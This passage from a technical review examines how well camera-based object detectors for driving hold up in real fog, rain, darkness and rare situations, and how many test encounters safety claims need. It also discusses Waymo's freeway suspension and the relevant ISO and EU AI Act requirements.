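Training with noise added to patches of images kept only one-eighth of its benefit on the new corruptions, while AugMix, which chains and blends random simple alterations, kept about three-fifths. A broad mixture of alterations is more likely to include something that resembles the new corruptions. The new corruptions weren't simply harder, because several networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation did about as well on them as on the old ones.

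None of these tests used real weather. The distance measure also worked poorly for brightness and, with AutoAugment, for fog, so an engineer can't rely on it to predict whether training on synthetic fog will help on a foggy road.

### Stylised training on real roads

Michaelis and colleagues trained one detector only on images repainted in the styles of paintings, and another on the ordinary images and the repainted copies together. Neural networks tend to rely heavily on texture, which many corruptions disturb. A car covered in brushstrokes is recognisable mainly by its shape, so the detector has to learn shapes as well. This stylised training doesn't imitate any particular kind of weather.

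They tested Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes with synthetic damage and on real images from BDD100K. For BDD100K, they trained on clear-weather images for the rain and snow tests, and on daytime images for the night test. The last column shows the gain as a fraction of the AP that the ordinary detector lost to the condition.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With stylised copies | Share of loss recovered |
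|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 15 synthetic corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Cityscapes, thickest synthetic fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | 42% |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | – |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 14% |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 12% |

The gain was 5.0 points on the synthetic corruptions and 0.6 in real snow. Much of that difference arises because the real conditions did less harm. In rain, the ordinary detector lost only 0.2 AP, so there was almost nothing to recover. Michaelis and colleagues point out that the "rainy" pictures often show wet roads but no falling rain. In snow and darkness, which are fairer tests, the stylised copies recovered about an eighth of the loss.

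Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic corruptions goes together with robustness to natural ones. The direction of the results supports them, because the stylised copies helped in every condition and lowered AP on clean images by only 0.1. But the relative improvement was much smaller on snowy roads (2.5%) than on corrupted Cityscapes (41%). The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so a difference of half a point could be chance.

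### Real rain and real darkness

The rain in BDD100K is mild, which leaves open how much harm real weather does. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) tested YOLOv3 on real images from three driving datasets. They also tested it on KITTI, a dataset of clear-weather street scenes, after adding rain and fog with software.

On the nuScenes collection, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 66.8 by day, 60.2 in rain and 41.7 at night. Synthetic rain on KITTI lowered mAP from 77.5 to 69.0, a drop similar to the one in real rain. Synthetic fog lowered it to 34.2, but none of the three real collections contains fog or snow, so that figure can't be compared with a real result.

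In the Waymo collection, AP for cars fell from 42.1 by day to 32.5 in rain, although the test had just 199 rainy images. The drop in mAP looks mild here too, from 35.5 to 32.5, but the rain figure covers only cars.

Darkness reduced accuracy far more. On the A*3D dataset, the AP for pedestrians of a detector using camera images fell from 55.5 by day to 19.5 at night. A second detector used lidar, which measures distances with its own laser pulses and needs no daylight, and its AP was 48.8 by day and 50.1 at night. The loss therefore came from the camera's images and not from harder night scenes, such as ones with more distant pedestrians.

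Night scenes made up about a quarter of the A*3D training images, well above the 10% that brought most of the gain with synthetic blur and noise, but a 36-point gap remained for pedestrians. Mirza and colleagues did not train a detector without night images, so the experiment can't show how much those images helped. Some pedestrians may be too dark in the night images for a detector to find, however it is trained.

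### 270,000 foggy street scenes

Fog is the condition that researchers most often simulate. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) tested on a large scale whether the simulation helps. They built Clear2Fog, a program that adds fog to clear photographs. It uses a neural network to estimate the distance of every pixel, then applies the standard fog formula. It sets the fog density, β, to about 3 divided by the visibility in metres, so a visibility of 150 metres corresponds to β = 0.02, the thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes. It makes the fog neutral grey and keeps its brightness within a range taken from more than 2,000 real foggy images.

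Across 440 comparisons, 22 volunteers judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic than those of an older dataset, Multifog KITTI, 93% of the time.

Mohamed and Huang took 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo collection and made two foggy versions of them. In one, visibility was always 150 metres. In the other, it varied between scenes from 50 to 300 metres. They trained Faster R-CNN and a smaller detector, YOLOX-S, on 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of each version, with three random seeds per setting. The test images came from 150 other Waymo scenes, in a clear version and two foggy ones. These are some of the mAP scores for Faster R-CNN:

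| Training images | Share used | Clear test | 150 m fog test | Mixed fog test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.203 |
| Clear | 100% | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.249 |
| 150 m fog | 10% | 0.234 | 0.258 | 0.246 |
| 150 m fog | 100% | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.305 |
| Mixed fog | 10% | 0.249 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Mixed fog | 75% | 0.298 | 0.311 | 0.303 |
| Mixed fog | 100% | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.312 |

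Using ten times as many images raised the scores by only 22 to 25%. This is probably in part because the 270,000 images come from just 270 scenes, so many of them are nearly alike.

In synthetic fog, training on foggy images improved accuracy about as much as the tenfold increase in data. A detector trained on 27,000 images with mixed fog scored 0.255 in the mixed test, slightly more than one trained on 270,000 clear images. However, training on fog lowered accuracy in clear air, where the detector trained on mixed fog at full scale scored 0.308, compared with 0.335 for the one trained on clear images.

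Mohamed and Huang's main claim is that training on 75% of the images with mixed fog works as well as training on 100% with fixed fog. The evidence is uneven. They found no significant difference for Faster R-CNN in the mixed test or for YOLOX-S in either foggy test. But in the 150-metre test, Faster R-CNN scored 0.311 with the smaller mixed set and 0.319 with the full fixed set, a significant difference. They also acknowledge that with three runs per setting, a statistical test can easily miss a real difference.

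At full size, where the two kinds of fog are easier to compare, mixed fog matched fixed fog in the 150-metre test and did better in the other two. Varying the density therefore seems not to reduce accuracy, even for a detector that will be used in only one density of fog, and it preserves more accuracy in clear air.

### The same detectors in real fog

Mohamed and Huang then tested the fully trained Faster R-CNN models on 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog collection. The model trained on clear images had an mAP of 0.065. The models trained on synthetic fog scored slightly lower, at 0.063 for fixed fog and 0.059 for mixed fog. Scores varied by only about 0.001 between seeds, so the order is probably not due to random variation in training. Training on fixed fog had raised mAP by 0.055 in the 150-metre synthetic test, but lowered it by 0.002 in real fog.

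The older fog software did no better. A detector trained on clear KITTI images and one trained on Multifog KITTI both scored 0.060.

Training on about 800 of the real fog images gave an mAP of 0.255, compared with 0.065. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the 0.255 covers only the 170 or so images set aside for testing, while the 0.065 covers all 1,140. But a fourfold difference is far too large for the choice of test images to explain.

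The failure here doesn't rule out simulation in general. Pouladi and colleagues cite earlier work on another sensor, lidar, in which adding simulated fog to the data improved the detection of objects in real fog.

### Fine-tuning and the learning rate

Training on synthetic fog might still be useful preparation for training on a small set of real images. To test this, Mohamed and Huang fine-tuned the fog-trained detectors on the 800 real images. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network.

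| Earlier training | Normal learning rate | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic fog | 0.255 | not reported |
| Waymo, fixed fog | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Waymo, mixed fog | 0.249 | 0.261 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.236 | 0.267 |

At the normal learning rate, all three detectors whose training included synthetic fog did worse than the one trained only on real fog. At ten times that rate, all three did slightly better. Results worsened again at twenty times the normal rate, and training broke down at fifty times. Lower rates left the scores as much as 40% below the real-only result. Mohamed and Huang's explanation is that the network needs large steps to move away from features that suit synthetic fog but not real fog.

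The gain is hard to accept because the table has no result for the real-only detector at the higher learning rate. The researchers tried six ranges of learning rate for the detectors trained with synthetic images but kept the real-only detector at the normal rate. The higher rate might have improved that detector too, in which case the synthetic images may have contributed nothing. The researchers also compared the rates on the same 170 test images they used for the final scores, so the best rate may partly fit those images. A fair comparison would choose a rate for each detector on the separate validation images and use the test images once.

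Even taken at face value, Clear2Fog's gain is small. Its best gain is 0.0057, while the real-only detector's standard deviation across three seeds was 0.0023. The paper's headline figure of 0.0117 is for Multifog KITTI.

The comparison also does not include a detector trained on clear Waymo images and then fine-tuned on real fog, so any benefit could come from the extra street scenes rather than the fog in them.

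Training on Multifog KITTI, which has fewer than 7,500 images, worked as well as training on 270,000 images from Waymo. More realistic-looking fog didn't help either. In a separate comparison on KITTI, with the same distance estimates for both methods, mixed fog from Clear2Fog led to an mAP of 0.272 and the older fog to 0.279, a difference well within the variation between runs. Colour casts that look wrong to a person apparently matter little to a detector, because contrast still falls with distance in the same way.

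### Fog or a different camera?

It is tempting to blame the poor scores on Seeing Through Fog on the difference between real and synthetic fog. But those images also come from another camera, another part of the world and a dataset with its own labelling habits. A table of the clear-trained detector's scores shows which measurement is missing:

| Camera and location | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
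| Waymo | 0.335 | 0.264 (synthetic, 150 m) |
| Seeing Through Fog | not reported | 0.065 (real) |

Synthetic fog lowered mAP by 0.071. Moving to the real foggy images lowered it by a further 0.199, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that loss came from the fog and how much from everything else that changed. If the detector scored only 0.10 on clear images from the second camera, the new camera and location would account for most of the failure, and no fog simulation could have prevented it. If it scored 0.30, real fog would be much more harmful than synthetic fog. The full Seeing Through Fog collection includes clear-weather images, so researchers could test this without recording anything new.

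The same doubt applies to the success of real training images. From the 800 real images, the detector learned about fog, but also about the new camera, the local roads and the way the dataset's labellers drew their boxes. Clear images from the same vehicle might have produced much of the improvement. A team that fits a new camera should therefore test its detector in clear weather first, or it may work on fog when the camera is the problem.

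### Objects that look unfamiliar

Fog makes the colours and surfaces of a bus fainter but does not replace them. *COCO-O*, by Mao, Chen and colleagues, is a harder test because it changes the appearance of the objects themselves. It contains 6,782 images from the web that show COCO's 80 classes in six unusual forms: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Driving does not require a detector to recognise a tattoo of a dog, but such images measure how much the detector depends on the colours and textures of ordinary photographs.

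Detectors that do better on COCO usually do better on COCO-O as well, so a raw score partly measures general quality. To remove that part, Mao and colleagues fitted a line to 11 older detectors and found that each extra point on COCO brought about 0.45 points on COCO-O. They define effective robustness as the distance above that line:

effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

Faster R-CNN scores 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O. Its effective robustness is −0.4, the difference between 16.4 and the 16.8 expected from its COCO score. It loses more than half its accuracy on COCO-O, which is normal for a detector of its generation.

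*SAM 3* (2025) reports COCO-O scores for the SAM 3 model and several other text-prompted detectors. The first four rows below come from Mao and colleagues. The remaining rows use the scores in *SAM 3*, with the last column calculated using Mao and colleagues' formula.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, stylised training | 36.1 | 20.4 | +4.1 |
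| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| Grounding DINO, small version | 45.7 | 35.3 | +14.7 |
| LLMDet, large version | 55.6 | 49.8 | +24.8 |
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 42.4 | +25.2 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 46.1 | 23.9 | +3.2 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | +30.3 |

Mao and colleagues found that the backbone mattered most among the older detectors. Changes to the later parts of the network made little difference, and training for longer improved scores on COCO without improving effective robustness. The best detector trained only on standard data reached an effective robustness of +7.9.

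Stylised training raised Faster R-CNN's score by 4.0 points on COCO-O, compared with 2.2 on the synthetic corruptions of COCO. The COCO-O gain may be inflated, because one of the benchmark's six kinds of image is paintings, and stylised training takes its textures from paintings. Mao and colleagues report only an average over the six kinds for this detector, so it is unclear whether the detector improved on the bad-weather images.

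SAM 3 loses almost nothing between the two collections, while the first four detectors in the table lose roughly half their accuracy. Other large pre-trained models had done well before it, including EVA, a model with about a billion parameters that Mao and colleagues ranked first on COCO-O. However, SAM 3's score of +30.3 is measured against a line that describes older detectors trained on COCO's photographs, for which cartoons were unfamiliar. SAM 3 learned from a much broader collection of images, and reached its COCO score without training on COCO. Mao and colleagues warn that large detectors may do well on COCO-O because they have already seen images like these. That exposure still makes the detectors more useful, since they can recognise more kinds of images, but their scores are weaker evidence of how they would handle an object or a kind of damage that their training images lack.

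The two versions of OWLv2 suggest that a detector can easily lose this breadth. The version partly trained on LVIS, which uses the same photographs as COCO with more detailed labels, scored 7.9 points higher than the other on COCO but 18.5 points lower on COCO-O. If the extra training caused the drop, a team that fine-tunes a large detector on its own street scenes could improve its test score while losing much of the robustness it chose the model for.

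*DINOv3* (2025) compares two networks of the same design and size on image classification, and the results also point to pre-training as the source of robustness. One network learned from ImageNet's labels, and the other learned to imitate a much larger pre-trained model. On ordinary photographs they were almost equal, at 89.6% and 88.9%. On drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object, the first scored 58.4% and the second 81.3%.

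### What a COCO-O average leaves out

The images of bad weather matter most for a vehicle, and they are also the easiest of the six forms. Faster R-CNN scored 25.1 on them and 9.8 on sketches. An average over all six can therefore change for reasons unrelated to driving. *Towards Domain-Generalized Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) reports a training method that helped a text-prompted detector most on weather and paintings, made almost no difference on sketches and lowered its score on tattoos. SAM 3's published result is a single average, so it does not show how well the model handles bad weather.

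Images from a web search may also inflate a detector's scores, because they often show one large object in the middle. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of text-prompted detectors on degraded images, found that these detectors were most robust on large, single objects. They were more robust on objects at least 96 pixels across than on those under 32 pixels, the size of a distant pedestrian. Mao and colleagues searched for several objects at once to get more crowded scenes, and found that the slightly higher share of single-object images in COCO-O had a negligible effect on scores. Even so, the tattoo images contain only 1.6 labelled objects each on average, far fewer than a busy street would.

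### When training gains carry over

Gains carried over best when the training images resembled the new ones in some way. This explains why overlaid copies helped against motion blur, and perhaps why painted textures helped on COCO-O. It also fits the results for large pre-trained detectors, whose training images are so varied that few pictures on the web are unlike all of them. Broad alterations to the training images are therefore a better choice than a single imitation of fog or noise when a team doesn't know the conditions in which its camera will be used, although the expected gain in real snow or darkness is small.

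Training on synthetic fog remains unproven for cameras in real fog. It clearly improved detection in more synthetic fog, but in the one large test in real fog, the camera and location also changed, and there was no benefit without real training images. A few hundred labelled images from the vehicle's own camera, some in clear weather and some in fog, would let a team measure the effect of fog separately from that of the new camera and location. Those images would also be the most useful for training, so the team would have to reserve some for the test.

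## Rare cases and how much testing a safety claim needs

A safety claim usually needs evidence that a detector almost never misses a person. A few hundred labelled images are too few to provide that, though they can show that the detector works badly in fog. The problem is worst for rare combinations, such as a cyclist in fog at night, which seldom appear in a test set and barely affect an average score.

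### When the average rises and a rare case gets worse

The table gives invented results for one detector before and after retraining. Each cell shows recall in per cent, and the means weight all cells equally.

| | Clear day | Clear night | Fog by day | Fog at night | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 95 → 96 | 88 → 90 | 80 → 86 | 69 → 80 | 83 → 88 |
| Pedestrians | 90 → 91 | 76 → 79 | 66 → 72 | 48 → 62 | 70 → 76 |
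| Cyclists | 88 → 92 | 73 → 80 | 64 → 76 | 39 → 20 | 66 → 67 |
| Mean | 91 → 93 | 79 → 83 | 70 → 78 | 52 → 54 | 73 → 77 |

The retrained detector finds only half as many cyclists in fog at night as the old one did, even though its overall mean is four points higher and its mean for every class and every condition has also risen. A team that broke its results down by class and by condition separately would see only improvement.

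Most tests pool all objects instead of giving each cell equal weight, so rare combinations count for even less. If 20 of 10,000 test objects are cyclists in fog at night, the drop from 39% to 20% means about four fewer detections and lowers pooled recall by 0.04 percentage points. A team that checked this cell separately would see the detector find 8 of 20 cyclists before retraining and 4 of 20 after, a difference that could easily be chance.

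A team also cannot check every combination of object class and conditions. Ten classes, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four ranges of distance make 600 combinations. A test set of 100,000 objects would average 167 per combination, but most of the objects would fall in the easy combinations.

### Unusual objects on the road

Engineers call rare and difficult situations corner cases. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes new objects, such as an unfamiliar animal in front of the car, from shifts in conditions, such as fog. Most corner-case datasets focus on new objects.

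*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the best-known set of rare driving cases, contains 1,500 street scenes with 5,937 objects that were both unusual and in or near the car's path, such as dogs, prams and traffic cones. Most of the scenes came from a collection of about a million. To search it, the team used lidar to find clusters of points standing above the ground, then discarded those that belonged to buildings or vegetation and any that an existing detector had already recognised as ordinary traffic. People then checked the remaining tenth of the scenes and kept 1,057, about one in a thousand of the original collection.

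Ordinary detectors did very badly on CODA. The best recall, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, was 12.8%, even though a box counted regardless of its label. The next table shows the six detectors trained on the Waymo collection.

| Detector | AP on Waymo | Recall on CODA | Recall on CODA, at most 10 boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN, Swin backbone | 44.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
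| Cascade R-CNN | 42.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 40.4 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.7 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 38.8 | 10.1 | 4.7 |

AP on ordinary traffic seems to be no guide to a detector's recall on unusual objects. In one comparison, the better a detector did on ordinary traffic, the worse it always did on unusual objects, but this may not mean that specialising in common objects makes a detector miss rare ones. Li and colleagues point out that a detector can raise its recall just by drawing more boxes. In another comparison, RetinaNet drew 86 boxes per image and Cascade R-CNN drew 21. The pattern disappears when each detector is limited to ten boxes per image, and it doesn't appear among the detectors trained on two other driving datasets.

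CODA's figures don't measure how often detectors miss objects on the road. More than 90% of its objects belong to classes outside ordinary traffic, which most of the detectors had never learned to label. The search also discarded objects that a detector had already recognised, so the remaining ones are harder than a random sample. The best detector's recall on the scenes found this way was 10.2%. Only 4% of the scenes are rainy and 9% were taken at night, so the dataset hardly tests how well detectors find unusual objects in bad conditions. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* begins to fill that gap with a foggy version of Lost and Found, an older dataset of small obstacles on the road.

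The detectors in CODA are old, and newer open-world detectors try to box objects from classes they weren't trained to recognize. *NEST* (2026) presents one of these. On one benchmark, its detector correctly labeled 42.5% of unknown objects as "unknown", against 14.4% for an earlier detector, and on another 29.8% against 28.7%. Part of the gain comes from using more of the 100 boxes allowed per image for unknown objects. When all the detectors used the same number of boxes for unknown objects, it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many as the others. These benchmarks use general photographs, not street scenes, and even the best result missed more than half of the unknown objects.

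Training helps a great deal once an object has a defined category and enough images. *ROADWork Dataset* (2024) found that large pre-trained models did poorly on roadworks, and that training on its own images raised AP for work-zone objects by 26.2 points. But someone has to know in advance that the object matters and then find examples of it.

In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) measured how rare those examples are by combining 11 driving datasets and having people inspect all 423,798 images for 90 rare classes, including construction workers, wheelchairs, loose animals and people on crutches. The work took eight months, at more than a minute per image. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. Rare classes are often ten times more frequent in CODA, because its makers selected scenes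 that contained them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of its encounters with some kind of object. An encounter here means one object that the vehicle approaches, and a miss means that the detector doesn't find it in time for the vehicle to react. If encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which such a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

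(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. To show that a miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 encounters without a single miss. If there are any misses, the number goes up:

| Misses | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
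| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The detector also has to be much better than the claim to pass reliably. One that misses 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 encounters without a miss only 5% of the time, while one that misses 1 in 100,000 would do so about 74% of the time. The team has to fix the size of the test beforehand, because extending it after each miss until the result is acceptable makes the bound too optimistic.

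Corner-case datasets are much too small for claims of this kind. A detector that found all 20 cyclists in a test in fog at night could still miss up to 14% of such cyclists. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories. It tests language models that describe video, not detectors, but the same limit applies. It averages about 19 clips per category, so a perfect score in one category would still allow an error rate of up to about 15%.

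The rarest classes in SearchAD occur at a rate of 50 in 344,966 images. At that rate, collecting 30,000 examples would require searching more than 200 million images, and most of the examples would also have to show different objects.

A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict, because a fleet that passed a million pedestrians a day would still fail to detect 100 of them.

A second sensor can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss fewer than 1 in 100 objects, a claim that about 300 encounters per sensor would support. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object fewer than 1 time in 10,000. Independence is the weak assumption here. Mirza and colleagues found that darkness affects the camera and not the lidar, but fog scatters both daylight and laser light. If both sensors fail in the same 0.1% of encounters, the pair misses at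 least 1 in 1,000 objects, however good each sensor is. It again takes thousands of encounters to show that they don't fail together.

### Why the frames of one video don't count separately

A camera that records 30 frames per second takes 300 pictures of a pedestrian during a ten-second approach. All 300 show the same coat, the same background and nearly the same fog, so if the detector fails on one frame, it will probably fail on the next. The 30,000 pictures from a hundred approaches are therefore too few to show a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, though 30,000 independent pictures might be enough.

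Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. For k encounters of m frames each,

n_eff = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between errors in frames of the same encounter. With k = 100 and m = 300, a correlation of 0.9 gives an effective size of 111, and even a correlation of only 0.1 gives 971. In the first case, a test without misses puts the bound near 3%, almost 300 times higher than the count of frames suggests. A claim about encounters should simply use 100, because the danger to a pedestrian depends on whether the detector finds them in time, and not on the share of frames in which it does.

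The same caution applies to published benchmarks. Mohamed and Huang's fog tests used images from 150 scenes, so they contain at most 150 independent samples of road and weather, no matter how many bounding boxes were labeled in the images.

Misses in different encounters can also share a cause, so a team learns less from fifty pedestrians on one road on one foggy evening than from fifty on different roads and evenings. A cautious team therefore groups its results by day and route and checks how much the miss rate varies between groups.

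Retraining raises another problem, because the record applies only to the old detector. A new version can miss objects that the old one found, as Pham's comparison showed. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to run each new version on recorded sensor data. This saves a great deal of driving. But if engineers study the misses and retrain until none remain, they have fitted the detector to those recordings, and a perfect score on them no longer supports a claim about new roads.

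### What simulation, targeted collection and importance sampling add

Simulation produces rare encounters cheaply. A simulator can place a cyclist in fog at night 30,000 times, each time with a different bicycle, road and density of fog. A test without misses then bounds the miss rate in the simulator. For the road,

real miss rate = simulated miss rate + δ

and δ, the difference between the two, is unknown. Showing that δ is below 1 in 10,000 takes roughly as many real encounters as testing without a simulator would have. There is good reason to worry about δ, since training on synthetic fog did not help with real fog in Mohamed and Huang's tests. Hoss and colleagues likewise consider real tests indispensable, because the interaction between sensors and their surroundings is hard to reproduce in software.

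Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a detector repeatedly misses rendered cyclists who carry a large box, engineers can stage that situation with a real cyclist and check whether the detector misses them too. Recordings look real but offer little control over rare hazards. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) tries an approach between recordings and simulation, testing planners on pairs of real scenes altered to show what would change if a hazard were there.

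Targeted collection means seeking out the rare case by driving when fog is forecast, staging encounters on a test track, or searching old recordings. It can increase the number of cyclists from 20 to 2,000, and if the detector finds them all, the bound falls from 14% to 0.15%. This assumes the collected cases resemble the ones drivers meet, but a dummy on a test track crosses where the engineers expect it, against a background they chose.

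Searching recordings for rare objects can return far more false hits than real ones. If 20 of 80,000 images show a wheelchair and a search tool wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it returns about 800 false hits alongside the 20 real ones. Embacher and colleagues tested how well current models rank images for each of their rare classes, with AP calculated over ranked images instead of boxes. The best model averaged 14.27 out of 100. Grounding DINO, the text-prompted detector, averaged 5.25, and only 0.59 for people such as police officers, construction workers and pedestrians with crutches. Some mistakes are easy to understand, such as when the best model returned ambulances in a search for medical staff or mistook a dirty windscreen for fog. Fine-tuning one of the weaker models raised its score from 9.14 to 12.06.

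The search tool can also bias the test. A tool similar to the detector finds the cyclists who are easy to see but misses those the detector would also miss, so the measured miss rate is too low. CODA's search has the opposite effect, making the miss rate too high. Having people look at every image avoids both biases, but this took more than 7,000 hours for SearchAD.

Importance sampling tests the dangerous situations more often than they occur, and then corrects for having done so. If f(x) is the share of real encounters that are of type x, and g(x) is their share of the test, each miss gets a weight of f(x)/g(x):

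estimated miss rate = (1/n) Σ miss(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Suppose cyclists in fog at night make up 1 in 1,000 encounters on the road but half of a test with 2,000 encounters. Each missed cyclist gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the detector misses 50 of these 1,000 cyclists and none of the other 1,000 objects, the estimated overall miss rate is 50 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1 in 20,000. An ordinary test of 2,000 encounters would have included about two such cyclists and would probably have shown no misses.

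The saving is smaller than it looks. Even if the detector finds all of the other 1,000 objects, the test only bounds their miss rate at 0.3%, so the upper bound on the overall miss rate is still above 1 in 400. The estimate is precise only for the situations the test concentrated on, so a team that wants to bound the overall rate also needs a large amount of ordinary driving.

The weights also assume that someone knows f. If cyclists in fog at night are really 1 in 200 encounters, the true rate is five times the estimate. A situation that nobody thought to include has g = 0, so it adds nothing to the estimate however often it happens.

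### Waymo's average and its freeway suspension

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has about the best average safety record in the field. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company's figure for serious crashes is a 95% reduction, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

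The same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three of the cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt in the construction zone and no car hit anything.

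Both facts can be true. An analysis of injury crashes doesn't count a car that drives into a closure and hits nothing, even if it endangers workers there. Freeway construction zones are also a small part of all driving, so even a high failure rate in them would hardly change an average over 270 million miles.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes similar earlier incidents in April and May, a pause in freeway rides, and a June recall of nearly 3,900 cars because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo had already made corrections before the November entries.

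None of this shows that an object detector failed. A car can detect every cone and still fail to infer that together they close the lane. According to the June recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which leaves the cause open. The reports on the November entries give no technical cause. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), thinks that automated vehicles identify what is on the road well but often can't understand context.

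Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called them recurring. None of these reports gives the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, which would be needed to decide between the two descriptions. The three cars that entered one closure count as roughly one encounter, since they presumably ran the same software in the same place. But shared software also means that every car in a fleet can repeat the same mistake.

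The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. If the cars had been entering 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an entry to show that the rate had fallen. The reports don't give a number that the DMV would accept.

### What safety standards require

Two international documents cover cars directly. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system can't handle the situation, such as when a working camera can't see through fog. Hoss and colleagues reviewed its 2019 edition, which required manufacturers to identify the events that can trigger dangerous behaviour, including bad weather, and to assess their effect. That edition gave examples of what to consider when testing perception but did not specify the tests. The full standard replaced it in 2022 and covers all levels of driving automation. It calls for manufacturers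 to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It calls for the dataset to have its own safety requirements, so a manufacturer has to analyse what the data leave out and how a gap could lead to a dangerous output. Neither document sets a miss rate or a number of test encounters.

Hoss and colleagues found that UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to support their claims about perception with at least the false negative and false positive rates, but it too leaves open how to measure them. The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping on motorways is more concrete and calls for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of the minimum field of view.

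For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published non-binding guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist or work with a human crew, but not yet those that act on their own. An applicant has to define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them fully, and test the trained model under both normal and adverse conditions.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

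*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also reflect the place and setting of use, and providers must identify gaps. A test set that mirrors real driving will contain hardly any cyclists in fog at night, so it can be representative but of little use for testing rare cases. A provider can add a second test set that targets those cases, since the article allows several datasets to meet the requirement together.

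The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Ways to achieve this include backup systems and fail-safe plans. Providers must state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metric they used. The article sets no threshold and doesn't require separate results for different conditions, so a single mAP figure might satisfy the wording.

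Neither article applies directly to most of the roles discussed here. The Act divides product laws into two lists, and for products covered by the second, Section B, it leaves nearly all the requirements to the products' own rules. Section B of the original annex, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains the laws on vehicles and aviation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

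| Use of the detector | Articles 10 and 15 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Not directly; the Commission has to take such requirements into account in future vehicle rules | None set |
| Drones and other aircraft | Not directly; the same holds for future aviation rules | None set |
| Industrial robots and construction machines | Not directly; new machinery requirements have to reflect them | By 2 August 2028 |
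| High-risk medical devices and other products in Section A | Apply | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic management | Apply | 2 December 2027 |

A model on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

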